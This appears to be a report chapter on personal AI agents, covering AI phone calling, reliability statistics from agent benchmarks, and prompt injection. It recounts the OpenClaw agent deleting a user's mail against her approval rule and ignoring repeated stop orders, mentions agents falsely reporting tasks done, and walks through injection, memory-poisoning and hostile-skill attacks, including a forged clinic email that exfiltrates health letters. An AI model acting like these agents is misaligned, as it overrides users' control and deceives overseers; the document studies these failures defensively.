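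For years Duplex needed a separately trained model for each kind of call, such as a restaurant booking. In November 2026 Google built it into Tasks, and it now works from a description in the user's own words. Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* presents the new feature as a continuation of the 2018 system. The feature currently calls only verified businesses in the United States.

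GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explains how Gemini calls a business for a user. Gemini first shows the user the number it will dial and the information it plans to share. The user can add acceptable alternatives, such as half past seven if seven is full. The person who answers hears that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line. If the business asks for something outside the plan, Gemini ends the call and reports back. The user can read a summary and a transcript afterwards.

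Gemini can't give out a card number or pay over the phone. Steele (2026) reports in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that Gemini needs approval before giving out payment details, but this presumably refers to web purchases.

In the dental errand, the clinic's request for a deposit would therefore end the call. The agent couldn't pay the wrong recipient, but the slot might be gone by the time the user rang back. If the receptionist asked about medication, Gemini could mention the blood thinners only if the user had included them in the plan. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it requires the user to foresee the receptionist's questions and the model to keep to the plan when pressed for an answer. GeekRadar notes that Google's account of the system gives no success rate for bookings at noisy restaurants.

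"Call for Me", an experiment that Google began in September on its Pixel 11 phones, gives the user more control during the call. Gemini dials from the user's own number and shows a live transcript, and the user can take over at any time. Finance.ua's *Google розширює Gemini для дзвінків до магазинів і ресторанів* reports that Gemini may give a business the user's name and contact details, but not card numbers. When a booking needs sensitive information, the user has to follow the transcript or join the call. Letting the user step in handles surprises better than hanging up, but a user who has to watch the call saves less time by delegating it.

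A receptionist who is told that the caller is an AI can decide whether to continue and what to say on a recorded line, but still can't be sure who the AI is calling for. A fraudster could play the same announcement, name a patient and ask for the date of that patient's next appointment. Staff should treat an AI caller with the same caution as any stranger who claims to be phoning for a patient.

A business can refuse future calls through its Google Business Profile or, during a call, ask the system to stop. The setting covers only Google's calls, so a clinic that wants no automated callers has to deal separately with Meta and any other company whose agents make calls.

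Businesses can reasonably complain about the time they spend answering agents' calls. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes how Woodward had Gemini call two car dealerships at once about a service appointment. It waited on hold, booked a time and added it to his calendar in under five minutes. At least one dealership presumably spent staff time on a call that brought it no work. When Google launched an earlier calling feature in 2025, TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?* raised the possibility that businesses would get many inquiries that never lead to bookings. People who have to wait on hold themselves will call two garages, perhaps three. An agent removes that limit, so the companies that offer agents have to set one. Google caps daily calls in "Call for Me" but hasn't disclosed the number.

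### Who gains most from voice

For someone who can't hold a phone steady or read well, speech may be the only practical way to use an agent without help. A blind user can already read and write messages with a screen reader, but asking aloud for a new appointment is much quicker than finding the right button on a clinic's website. Someone who is deaf, stammers or speaks little English can type a request and have the agent call the receptionist, as long as the clinic hasn't opted out of such calls.

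The people who benefit most from voice may also get the worst service. Ray and colleagues make this point about accents, and it probably applies even more to impaired speech. A company that promotes voice as an accessibility aid should therefore publish results for the people it is meant to help, including how often the agent completes their tasks.

Safeguards that depend on seeing a screen can also exclude these users. A blind customer can't check the amount on a display unless a screen reader speaks it, and a fingerprint check verifies who is approving a payment without describing the payment to them. A better spoken approval would state the recipient, the amount and the date in the same order every time, then ask the user to repeat the amount instead of answering "yes". Someone who finds speech difficult could enter the amount on a keypad with raised markings.

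## Reliability: errors over long chains of everyday tasks

The agent that moved the dental appointment made eight tool calls. If it gets each call right 98% of the time, it will complete the whole errand correctly about 85% of the time. Longer jobs go wrong much more often, even when the agent is just as good at each step.

### How small errors add up

If each of a job's *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and no step affects another, the probability that all of them succeed is *p*ⁿ.

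| Success per step | 8 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 92% | 74% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |

Raising per-step reliability from 98% to 99.9% cuts errors to one-twentieth. Over 300 steps, a job that would almost never succeed at the lower rate succeeds three times in four.

An agent's steps aren't independent, because one error can cause others. If the agent takes the wrong clinic's number from an old email, it will phone that clinic, pay it a deposit and send the sister there. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that the risk of failure at each step rises as a run goes on, so the formula overestimates the chance of success on long runs. The paper advises planning for a lower success rate than the formula predicts.

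Differences between jobs, by contrast, raise the completion rate for a given average accuracy per step. Suppose half of a user's 30-step jobs are so routine that the agent makes no errors, and in the other half it gets 96% of steps right. It still averages 98% per step, but it completes 65% of the jobs, compared with 55% if it were 98% accurate on every job, because the errors are concentrated in the hard half.

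Checking can make a much larger difference. If the agent checks every step, notices 90% of its errors and retries those steps once, its success rate per step becomes 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.98, or about 99.8%. It then completes 93% of 30-step jobs. If it notices only half of its errors, it completes 74%.

This calculation assumes that the check never rejects correct work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a model that has misread a date may well misread it again, so comparing the date with the clinic's confirmation is better than asking the model to reread it. The calculation also assumes that the agent can redo the step, but it can't redo a message that someone has already read.

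### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report average success, the share of attempts that succeed. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. The similarly named pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate five versions of a function and keep the one that passes the tests, but pass^k is more relevant to an agent that must pay the rent correctly every month.

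Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^k. Suppose both succeed in 80% of attempts at ten errands. The first always completes the same eight and always fails the other two, so its pass^5 is 80%. The second has an 80% chance of completing each errand on every attempt, so its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The first agent is much easier to use, because its user can learn which two errands to do themselves.

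OpenAI released a figure of this kind for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If the attempts were independent, its average success rate must lie between 62.5%, if it always fails the same questions, and about 91%, if it is equally likely to fail any question.

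Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure more than repeated success. Their twelve measures cover four properties:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs produce the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent copes with failed tools, changed data formats and reworded requests.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence indicates when it is right.
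- **Safety:** how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are.

The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. It used 165 research and file-handling tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but the team left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

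Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of results by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a high score can mean that an agent consistently fails the task.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. This is a problem for a personal agent, since its user might write "cancel my subscription" one month and "end my plan" the next.

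Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not always at identifying which answers were wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every errand and completes 80% of them has estimated its success rate perfectly, but its user still can't tell which errands to check. On GAIA, newer models weren't noticeably better at separating their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

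The study used only two benchmarks, each with one harness, and the researchers chose how to weight the measures in the overall score. It also predates GPT-6 Astra. The results are good evidence that accuracy can improve much faster than reliability, but they don't show how reliable the best agents were by the end of 2026.

### Finished tasks and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's policy, finding receipts in email, matching them to bank charges and getting employee details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email changes what it should submit.

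A scoring program checks the final state of the computer at an average of 27 points per job. The partial score gives credit for each part the agent got right, while full completion requires everything to be right. Steel.dev, a vendor that tracks published results, listed both kinds of score in late November:

| Model or agent | Who ran the test | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
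| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's authors | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI, a co-author | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Sai | Simular, its maker and a co-author | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its maker | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, its maker | Not listed | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, its maker | 41.7% | 77.9% |

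Agents clearly improved between June and November, but the rows aren't fully comparable. Some tests used a later release of the benchmark, OpenAI used only the benchmark's offline tasks, and Anthropic modified tasks and grading for the Fable 5.1 run. Even with those changes, Fable 5.1 left more than half of the tasks incomplete.

Partial credit is easy to mistake for finished work. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took Sai's partial-credit score to mean that it could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help, but Sai had fully completed only 28.3%. Sai also had a higher partial-credit score than Claude Opus 5 but finished fewer tasks. A personal agent can even earn partial credit for a result that is worse than doing nothing, such as cancelling a dental appointment without booking a new one.

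GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of jobs that take a person under 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. On the older OSWorld benchmark, where a typical task takes about two minutes, the best system scored 90.2% in August, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* could generally click the right buttons and write working code. They failed more often because they forgot a requirement, missed a message that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted without checking. Less than 7% of their activity went to recovering from and repairing errors, and the earlier calculation suggests that better checking could improve their results a lot.

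More computing power improved results only modestly. Claude Opus 4.8 generated about six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored about five points higher on partial credit and eight points higher on full completion. At about $72 per job, having it do every job twice and compare the results to catch mistakes would be expensive.

### Tests on mail, calendars and shopping

Many tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are professional work in research, design and engineering. Several newer tests are closer to what a personal agent does. *MyPCBench* (2026) gives the agent a computer that already contains one person's bank transactions, email threads, calendar entries and travel bookings. An agent that can place a delivery order may still fail if it can't work out which restaurant the user orders from every Friday. These tasks are shorter (Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages about 46 steps), so a mistake is more likely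 to come from misunderstanding the person than from losing track of the task.

*EComAgentBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to shopping. It spreads the shopper's requirements across several sources instead of putting them all in the request, and records which requirement the agent missed. An agent could buy a good coat and still fail because it overlooked the shopper's size.

*VibeLifeBench* (2026) follows an assistant through a series of stages while the user's circumstances change. Agents passed fewer checks as time went on, and did worst on the final checks and on those that connected different stages. Its recommendations include recording decisions in notes and the calendar instead of leaving them in a chat reply. That would help when an agent plans a trip over several weeks and has to remember in the third week the budget the user set in the first.

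IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of challenging everyday tasks, at about a seventh of the cost. This comparison helps customers choose between OpenAI's models, but they would also need to know how often each one gets an errand wrong.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because the agent has to succeed more often.

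A simple model explains the gap by assuming that the risk of failure is constant for each minute of human work. Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of *T* completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*T*). Its 80% horizon is about a third of *T* and its 99% horizon is about 1.5% of *T*, so if its 50% horizon were ten hours, the other two would be about 3.2 hours and nine minutes.

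METR fits its curve to actual results, so its horizons needn't follow these ratios. A mixture of easy and hard tasks of the same length would widen the gap. Still, the simple model shows how an agent with a headline horizon of many hours can make frequent mistakes on errands. The same agent would fail about 2% of tasks that take a person 20 minutes. A user who gave it ten of these a week would see at least one failure in about one week out of five.

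Time horizons are measured mainly on software tasks, and *OSWorld 2.0* gives some reason to doubt that they apply to everyday computer use. Among tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. In one task, a pop-up drifts across a hotel-booking page. A person can close it easily, but an agent working from screenshots clicks where the close button was when the screenshot was taken.

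Some of these difficulties may disappear with better access, since a personal agent that books through a connector would never see the pop-up. In *OSWorld 2.0*, jobs that took people longer were still generally harder for agents. A software horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to how long an agent can keep working, but it poorly predicts how often the agent will get a family's travel booking right.

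### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, whose OpenClaw agent deleted her mail in February 2026, knew more than most users about the risks. She is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, so her job is to keep AI systems doing what people intend. The agent had performed well on her test inbox for weeks, according to TechBriefly (2026).

In her main inbox, OpenClaw was supposed to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Her screenshots, which Willison (2026) describes, include the commands it ran instead. It searched the inbox in batches of 20, then moved on to trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. This step was labelled the "Nuclear option" in a comment in the command, and another comment read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

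At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, so she ran to her Mac mini and shut down all of the agent's processes. Yue lost more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly.

Yue's explanation, that compaction removed her instruction to wait, is plausible and accounts for the good results on the much smaller test inbox. But CoClaw, a community site, cautions that public evidence doesn't independently confirm it.

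Yue's orders to stop must have failed for some other reason. The harness may have held them until the current run ended, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. In either case, she was trying to stop a program by sending it more text. A stop button that ended the process would have worked regardless of how the model responded to her messages.

Afterwards, the agent admitted breaking her rule and promised not to do it again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). The promise did little to prevent a repeat, because the next compaction could remove the rule again unless the harness stored it and loaded it every time.

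OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, it introduced notes that Codex can keep from one context window to the next and a way to search earlier windows. The model can therefore recover a lost instruction, but only if it searches for it. It would be safer to keep the user's restrictions outside the summary and add them to every prompt.

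Yue may have been able to recover the mail, since Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days. If so, the agent's mistake was bad but fairly easy to undo. Sending 200 unwanted replies in the same few minutes would have done far more damage.

### Weighing errors by their cost

A simple way to compare errors is to multiply how often each one happens, how much damage it does if uncorrected, and the chance that nobody can undo it. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much the last factor matters.

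| Error | Frequency | Damage if it stands | Chance that nobody can undo it | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code change | 2% | $500 | 1% | $0.10 |
| Wrong message to an employer | 0.2% | $500 | 90% | $0.90 |

The agent makes mistakes in code ten times as often as in messages, but the messages cause nine times as much harm on average. A programmer can usually catch a bad change with a test and restore the old version. If the agent tells an employer about the user's medical treatment, a correction may clear up a misunderstanding but can't make the employer forget the treatment.

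This calculation leaves out the work of undoing errors, which can be considerable even when nothing is permanently lost. Whether a user can undo an error also depends on when someone notices it. A user can easily cancel a wrong hotel booking on the day the agent makes it, but perhaps not after the free cancellation period ends.

Rabanser and colleagues use a related formula, multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity of the violation. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. On τ-bench, serious violations were rare in the newest models, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A personal agent with access to its user's money could make the same kind of mistake.

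Cost comparisons between models often omit this damage. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman argues that customers should look at the price per task, since a cheap model may need dozens of retries and human corrections. Retries do cost money, but when an errand involves other people, the harm from the first wrong attempt may outweigh the cost of all the computing, and a retry won't undo it.

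Makers could therefore reduce harm most by focusing on the few steps that are hard to reverse. An agent can search the mailbox quickly, then take much more care over a message's recipient and wording before sending it. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes an optional safeguard for business customers that requires the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions.

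### Errors that nobody notices

Yue at least saw the commands as they ran. In the expense-claim task from *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent read the account rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the claim, but the result could still contain wrong fields or lack supporting documents. A user told only that the claim had been submitted would have no reason to check it, and the accounts department might find the mistake weeks later.

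Some reports of success are entirely false, such as the voice agent's claim in *τ-Voice* that it had updated an address. Perhaps more often, the agent takes some action but wrongly reports that this completed the task. Both errors can spread if the harness saves the report to memory, because later sessions will treat the task as done.

Asking the agent whether it is sure gives limited protection, since the GAIA results suggest that models often can't distinguish their failures from their successes. Evidence from the other party is better. For the dental errand, the harness could require a booking reference before the agent can report success. For a payment, it could show the user the wallet's receipt instead of the model's description.

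Higher reliability also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. A user whose agent gets one errand in five wrong will keep checking its work, but if the rate is one in 200, the user has to read 199 correct reports to find the bad one, and most people will stop long before then. The more reliable agent is still much better overall, but its mistakes will go unnoticed for longer, so developers should put more effort into automatic checks as their agents improve.

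### Human assistants also make mistakes

Defenders of personal agents can fairly point out that people also forget appointments and send messages to the wrong person. On the older OSWorld, human testers completed only 72.4% of the short tasks, according to gentic.news, and the best agents now do considerably better. Agents don't get tired, and they can keep a complete record of what they did. Many users also have no human assistant, so their alternative to using an agent is to do the errand themselves or leave it undone.

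People still seem to do better than agents on longer jobs. Ellis (2026), in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, reports significant gaps between agents and people in a November test across computers, phones and the web. Two people completed each *OSWorld 2.0* job, but only to confirm that it was possible, so we can't infer from this how often an ordinary assistant would succeed.

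Human and machine mistakes also differ in ways that an error rate doesn't capture. A human assistant unsure of an instruction would probably ask before deleting 200 emails, and would work slowly enough for someone to intervene. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra can fill out forms and navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026), which would leave less time to stop a mistake.

Human assistants working for different families make different mistakes, but millions of people may use the same AI model. If an update makes that model misread a common date format, it could book clinic appointments on the wrong day for thousands of them at once. The maker can also correct the fault for everyone together, which no employer of human assistants can do, but by then the clinics will have given the appointments those people needed to other patients.

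## Hidden instructions in mail, web pages and files

Anyone who knows a person's email address can put text in that person's mailbox. When only people read mail, a stranger's message can do harm only by persuading someone. A personal agent can read the message and act on it before its user has seen it. The errors described so far were accidental, but in a prompt injection an outsider deliberately causes the error by writing instructions for the agent into an email, a web page or a shared file.

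### Why models obey text they should only read

The role labels in an agent's prompt are meant to separate orders from information. Developers train models to obey text labeled as the user's, and to treat text labeled as a tool's, such as an email, only as information. If models reliably followed these labels, an agent would never obey instructions in an email.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether they do. The team put identical passages of web text under each label in turn and recorded the numbers that the model computed as it processed them. Since only the label changed, they could train a small classifier to identify a passage's label from these numbers. They then gave the tool label to messages that people had written to chatbots. How the text sounded affected the classifier's output far more than the label did. It gave the user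 label an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and the correct tool label no more than 20%.

This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send a private file to an outsider, changing only the text around the command. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as a user's request, and 70% when it registered most strongly. They tested models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in the larger models behind commercial agents.

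A model can still resist many attacks because they resemble examples from its training. Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely mostly on this resemblance, which would explain why they do well on standard tests but fail when a person tries new wording. Relying on resemblance also causes problems for users, because a model trained to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will sometimes refuse its own user.

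In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. They have no equivalent for a language model, which receives instructions and data as one sequence of text.

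### A forged email from the clinic

In the dental errand, an attack could go like this:

1. An attacker sends the user an email that seems to come from the clinic and mentions rescheduling. It also contains text meant for the agent, perhaps in white letters on a white background, which presents forwarding some of the user's mail as a normal part of changing an appointment.
2. A few days later, the user asks the agent to move the appointment. The agent searches the mailbox for the clinic's name and opens both the real confirmation and the forgery.
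3. The harness adds both emails to the model's context, and the model takes the hidden text as part of its task.
4. The agent finds the user's letters from their health insurer and forwards them to the attacker.
5. It then phones the clinic, moves the appointment and reports that it has done so.

The report is true, and the user got what they asked for, so they have little reason to look further. The attacker needed no password and didn't have to know when the agent would open the email.

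The attack can fail at several points. The mail provider may filter out the forgery, the model may recognise the trick, or the harness may ask the user before sending anything to a new address. An agent with permission to read mail but not send it couldn't have forwarded the letters from that mailbox, though it might have had another way to send them.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. An agent that reads only its user's own notes never reads the attacker's text. An agent that browses the web without access to any accounts has nothing private to steal, and an agent with no outside channel can't send the attacker what it finds.

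A personal agent has all three as soon as someone connects it to a mailbox and lets it send mail, because a mailbox holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send mail to anyone. Data can also leave in ways that are easy to overlook. When an agent loads an image from a website, it sends that site a web address, which can contain stolen text. A link that the user clicks can carry data in the same way.

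An attacker can use a calendar alone to plant instructions and extract private data. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a flaw that the security firm Miggo found. An outsider sent an invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the outsider could read the new event. The flaw has since been fixed.

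Willison lists more than a dozen products with such flaws between April 2023 and mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. Their makers fixed almost all the flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent to an attacker. That is harder for a personal agent, because much of its job is sending things to people. It is harder still when a user combines tools from several makers, because none of them controls the whole combination.

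The trifecta covers only data theft. A malicious email could also lead an agent to delete messages, pay the wrong clinic or save false information to its memory, none of which requires sending private data to the attacker.

### Counting the routes

Suppose a user connects an agent to their mail, calendar, chat, shared documents and web browser, and gives it read-only access to their bank account. Outsiders can put text in all six, including the bank account, because whoever sends a payment can write its reference line. The agent can send data out through all of them except the bank account.

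Text that arrives through any of the six accounts could make the agent send data out through any of the five that can send, including the one it arrived through, for up to 6 × 5 = 30 routes. Six separate tools, each confined to one account, would have at most five routes, because a hostile calendar invitation, for example, could only make the calendar tool misuse the calendar.

The number of routes grows faster than the number of accounts. A seventh account that accepts outsiders' text and can send data would add 12 routes, for a total of 42. Blocking the agent from sending through one of the original accounts would remove six routes.

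Some of these possible routes are much more useful to an attacker than others. For example, an email can hold far more text than a payment reference, which has room for only a few words. But an attacker needs only one route that works, and the user may have connected the accounts months apart without considering how they combine.

### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks that reached the model, 8.0% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own, and 1.4% succeeded after Anthropic added its latest safeguards, such as software that scans web content for hidden instructions. The company warned that even a 1% success rate was a "meaningful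 risk".

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in that test succeeded against the newer models Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, even without the extra safeguards. The company then switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. These succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With the current safeguards, which also compare each action with the user's request, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts per environment for the newer test.

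The older safeguards did little against the stronger attacks. In November they had cut Opus 4.5's rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, but on the newer test they cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%. A low rate therefore measures defence only against the attacks tested, and the current rates of zero may also rise when someone writes better attacks.

In Meta's tests, the success rate of hidden instructions depended heavily on the kind of content that carried them. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers a model that Meta released two months before its Muse agent, tested without the defences that a finished product would add. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hostile text is meant to trigger actions such as unauthorised bank transfers, attacks succeeded in 0.7% of 949 cases on the first try and in 2.5% when the attacker had up to five tries. When the researchers hid instructions in a software project's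 documentation, the rates were 24.2% and 68.2%. Coding agents normally take some of their instructions from such files, which may be why the model obeyed the hidden ones so often.

Gray Swan, an outside security company, also attacked several models with its own private set of attacks, and Meta published the results. The table gives the share of the attacker's goals that at least one attempt achieved:

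| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 6.5% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 9.4% | 45.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 6.1% | 31.8% | 66.6% |

All five models had successors by the end of 2026, so the table is a better guide to the effect of repeated attempts than to the safety of current products. An attacker with one try would almost always fail against the first four models. With 100 tries, an attacker would achieve nearly a tenth of their goals against the strongest of those four.

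The formula for leaks from memory applies here too. If each hostile item has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Gray Swan's results suggest that the formula can be roughly right or too pessimistic. For Opus 4.8 it predicts 9.5% after 100 attempts, close to the measured 9.6%, although rounding makes the match less impressive. For Gemini it predicts 63%, well above the measured 45.5%, presumably because some goals were much harder than others.

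Few people will receive 1,000 hostile emails that get past a spam filter, but an attacker can email a million users of the same agent, and a success rate of 0.1% would give 1,000 victims. Ordinary errors are more or less random, but an attacker can look for inputs that cause them by testing different wordings and sending only the best one. This is why Willison dismisses products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in security.

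### Altered memory, identity files and skills

An attack can do damage after the agent has finished reading the hostile text. OpenClaw starts each session by loading its memory and its identity files, which describe the user and how the agent should behave. It also has skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes programs for particular jobs. If an attacker uses an email to change any of these, the change can affect later sessions long after the user has deleted the email.

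Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured the effects of such changes. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with a live Gmail account, local files and the payment service Stripe in test mode, so no real money moved. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing a passport scan to a stranger, refunding all recent customers or permanently deleting mail. They tested four models on 88 cases each, 12 with untouched files and 76 with one kind of altered content, and ran every case five times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

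| What the team altered | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

In one case, the researchers added a false note to memory that the user regularly issued a batch of refunds. When someone later asked for the usual refunds, the agent paid them without checking first. Without the note, it had treated the same request as a serious financial step and asked before acting. In another case, they added a web address to the user's profile as a backup location, and the agent uploaded login credentials there. It recognised that the credentials were sensitive but mistook the address for the user's own.

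Better judgment helps a model less when an attack is in a script than when it is in written instructions. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 3.3% of cases when a skill's written instructions called for it, but in every case when the skill contained a hostile script, which the agent ran without reading.

The study provides less evidence on how an outsider would make these changes. Wang and colleagues planted the false memories and identities by messaging the agent on Telegram, the channel its owner would use, so the model had good reason to accept them. They also assumed that the user had already installed the hostile skill.

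*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could plant false memories in an agent by email. The attacker could send only one message and got no feedback from the victim's agent. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, did not reveal it in its reply, and behaved differently because of it in a later session. In 56 cases reserved for testing, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the false memories was that the daily limit on the user's Zelle payments had gone up to $10,000 (The Hacker News, *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents*, 2026).

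Several features that make an agent convenient also hide this attack. The chat normally leaves out the agent's tool calls, so the user doesn't see it edit a memory file, and few people open those files. When the agent checks mail on a schedule, it may message the user only if it finds something urgent. The attack generally succeeded less often when the user had asked for the task and could read the reply.

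The results have two important limits. Each test began with the email already in the inbox, so the tests don't show how many such emails a spam filter or sender check would stop. Simple versions of the attack mostly failed, and the successful emails came from a model the researchers had trained to write them. Training such a model takes more skill than most fraudsters have, although one person could build the tool and sell it to others.

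A planted memory could also get around the read-only limit on a dot's background research, because it would remain when the dot regained its full tools. These studies don't establish that dots are vulnerable to this attack. But TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes a related flaw in ChatGPT, which OpenAI fixed in December 2025. Researchers at the security firm Radware found that instructions in an email could be saved in ChatGPT's memory or spread to other people through the victim's mailbox.

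When Wang and colleagues instructed OpenClaw to wait for approval before changing its own files, the share of hostile changes it accepted fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. But it also rejected at least 86.8% of legitimate changes, so the agent would hardly learn anything.

### Skills written by strangers

OpenClaw's users can download skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Users install these skills on purpose and expect the agent to follow them, so an attacker who publishes a hostile skill doesn't have to trick the model into obeying an email.

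Automatic scanning is a weak safeguard. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a study that compared three scanners on 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. More than 80% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner, and all three agreed on only 0.69%. This is partly because the scanners look for different things. For example, one searches for bundled malware, while another looks for risky instructions. A flag doesn't prove that a skill is hostile, but an author who wants to get past a single scanner has many opportunities to do so.

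Badly written skills are a separate problem. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available skills had at least one vulnerability. Many of these vulnerabilities are probably careless mistakes, but an attacker could still exploit them.

Ordinary phone apps and OpenClaw's skills both come from strangers, but users decide when to open an app, while OpenClaw chooses when to use its skills and how to combine them. In Goldman (2026), *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University worries about permissions that users set wrongly. Because OpenClaw makes these choices itself, a small mistake with one permission can have much wider effects.

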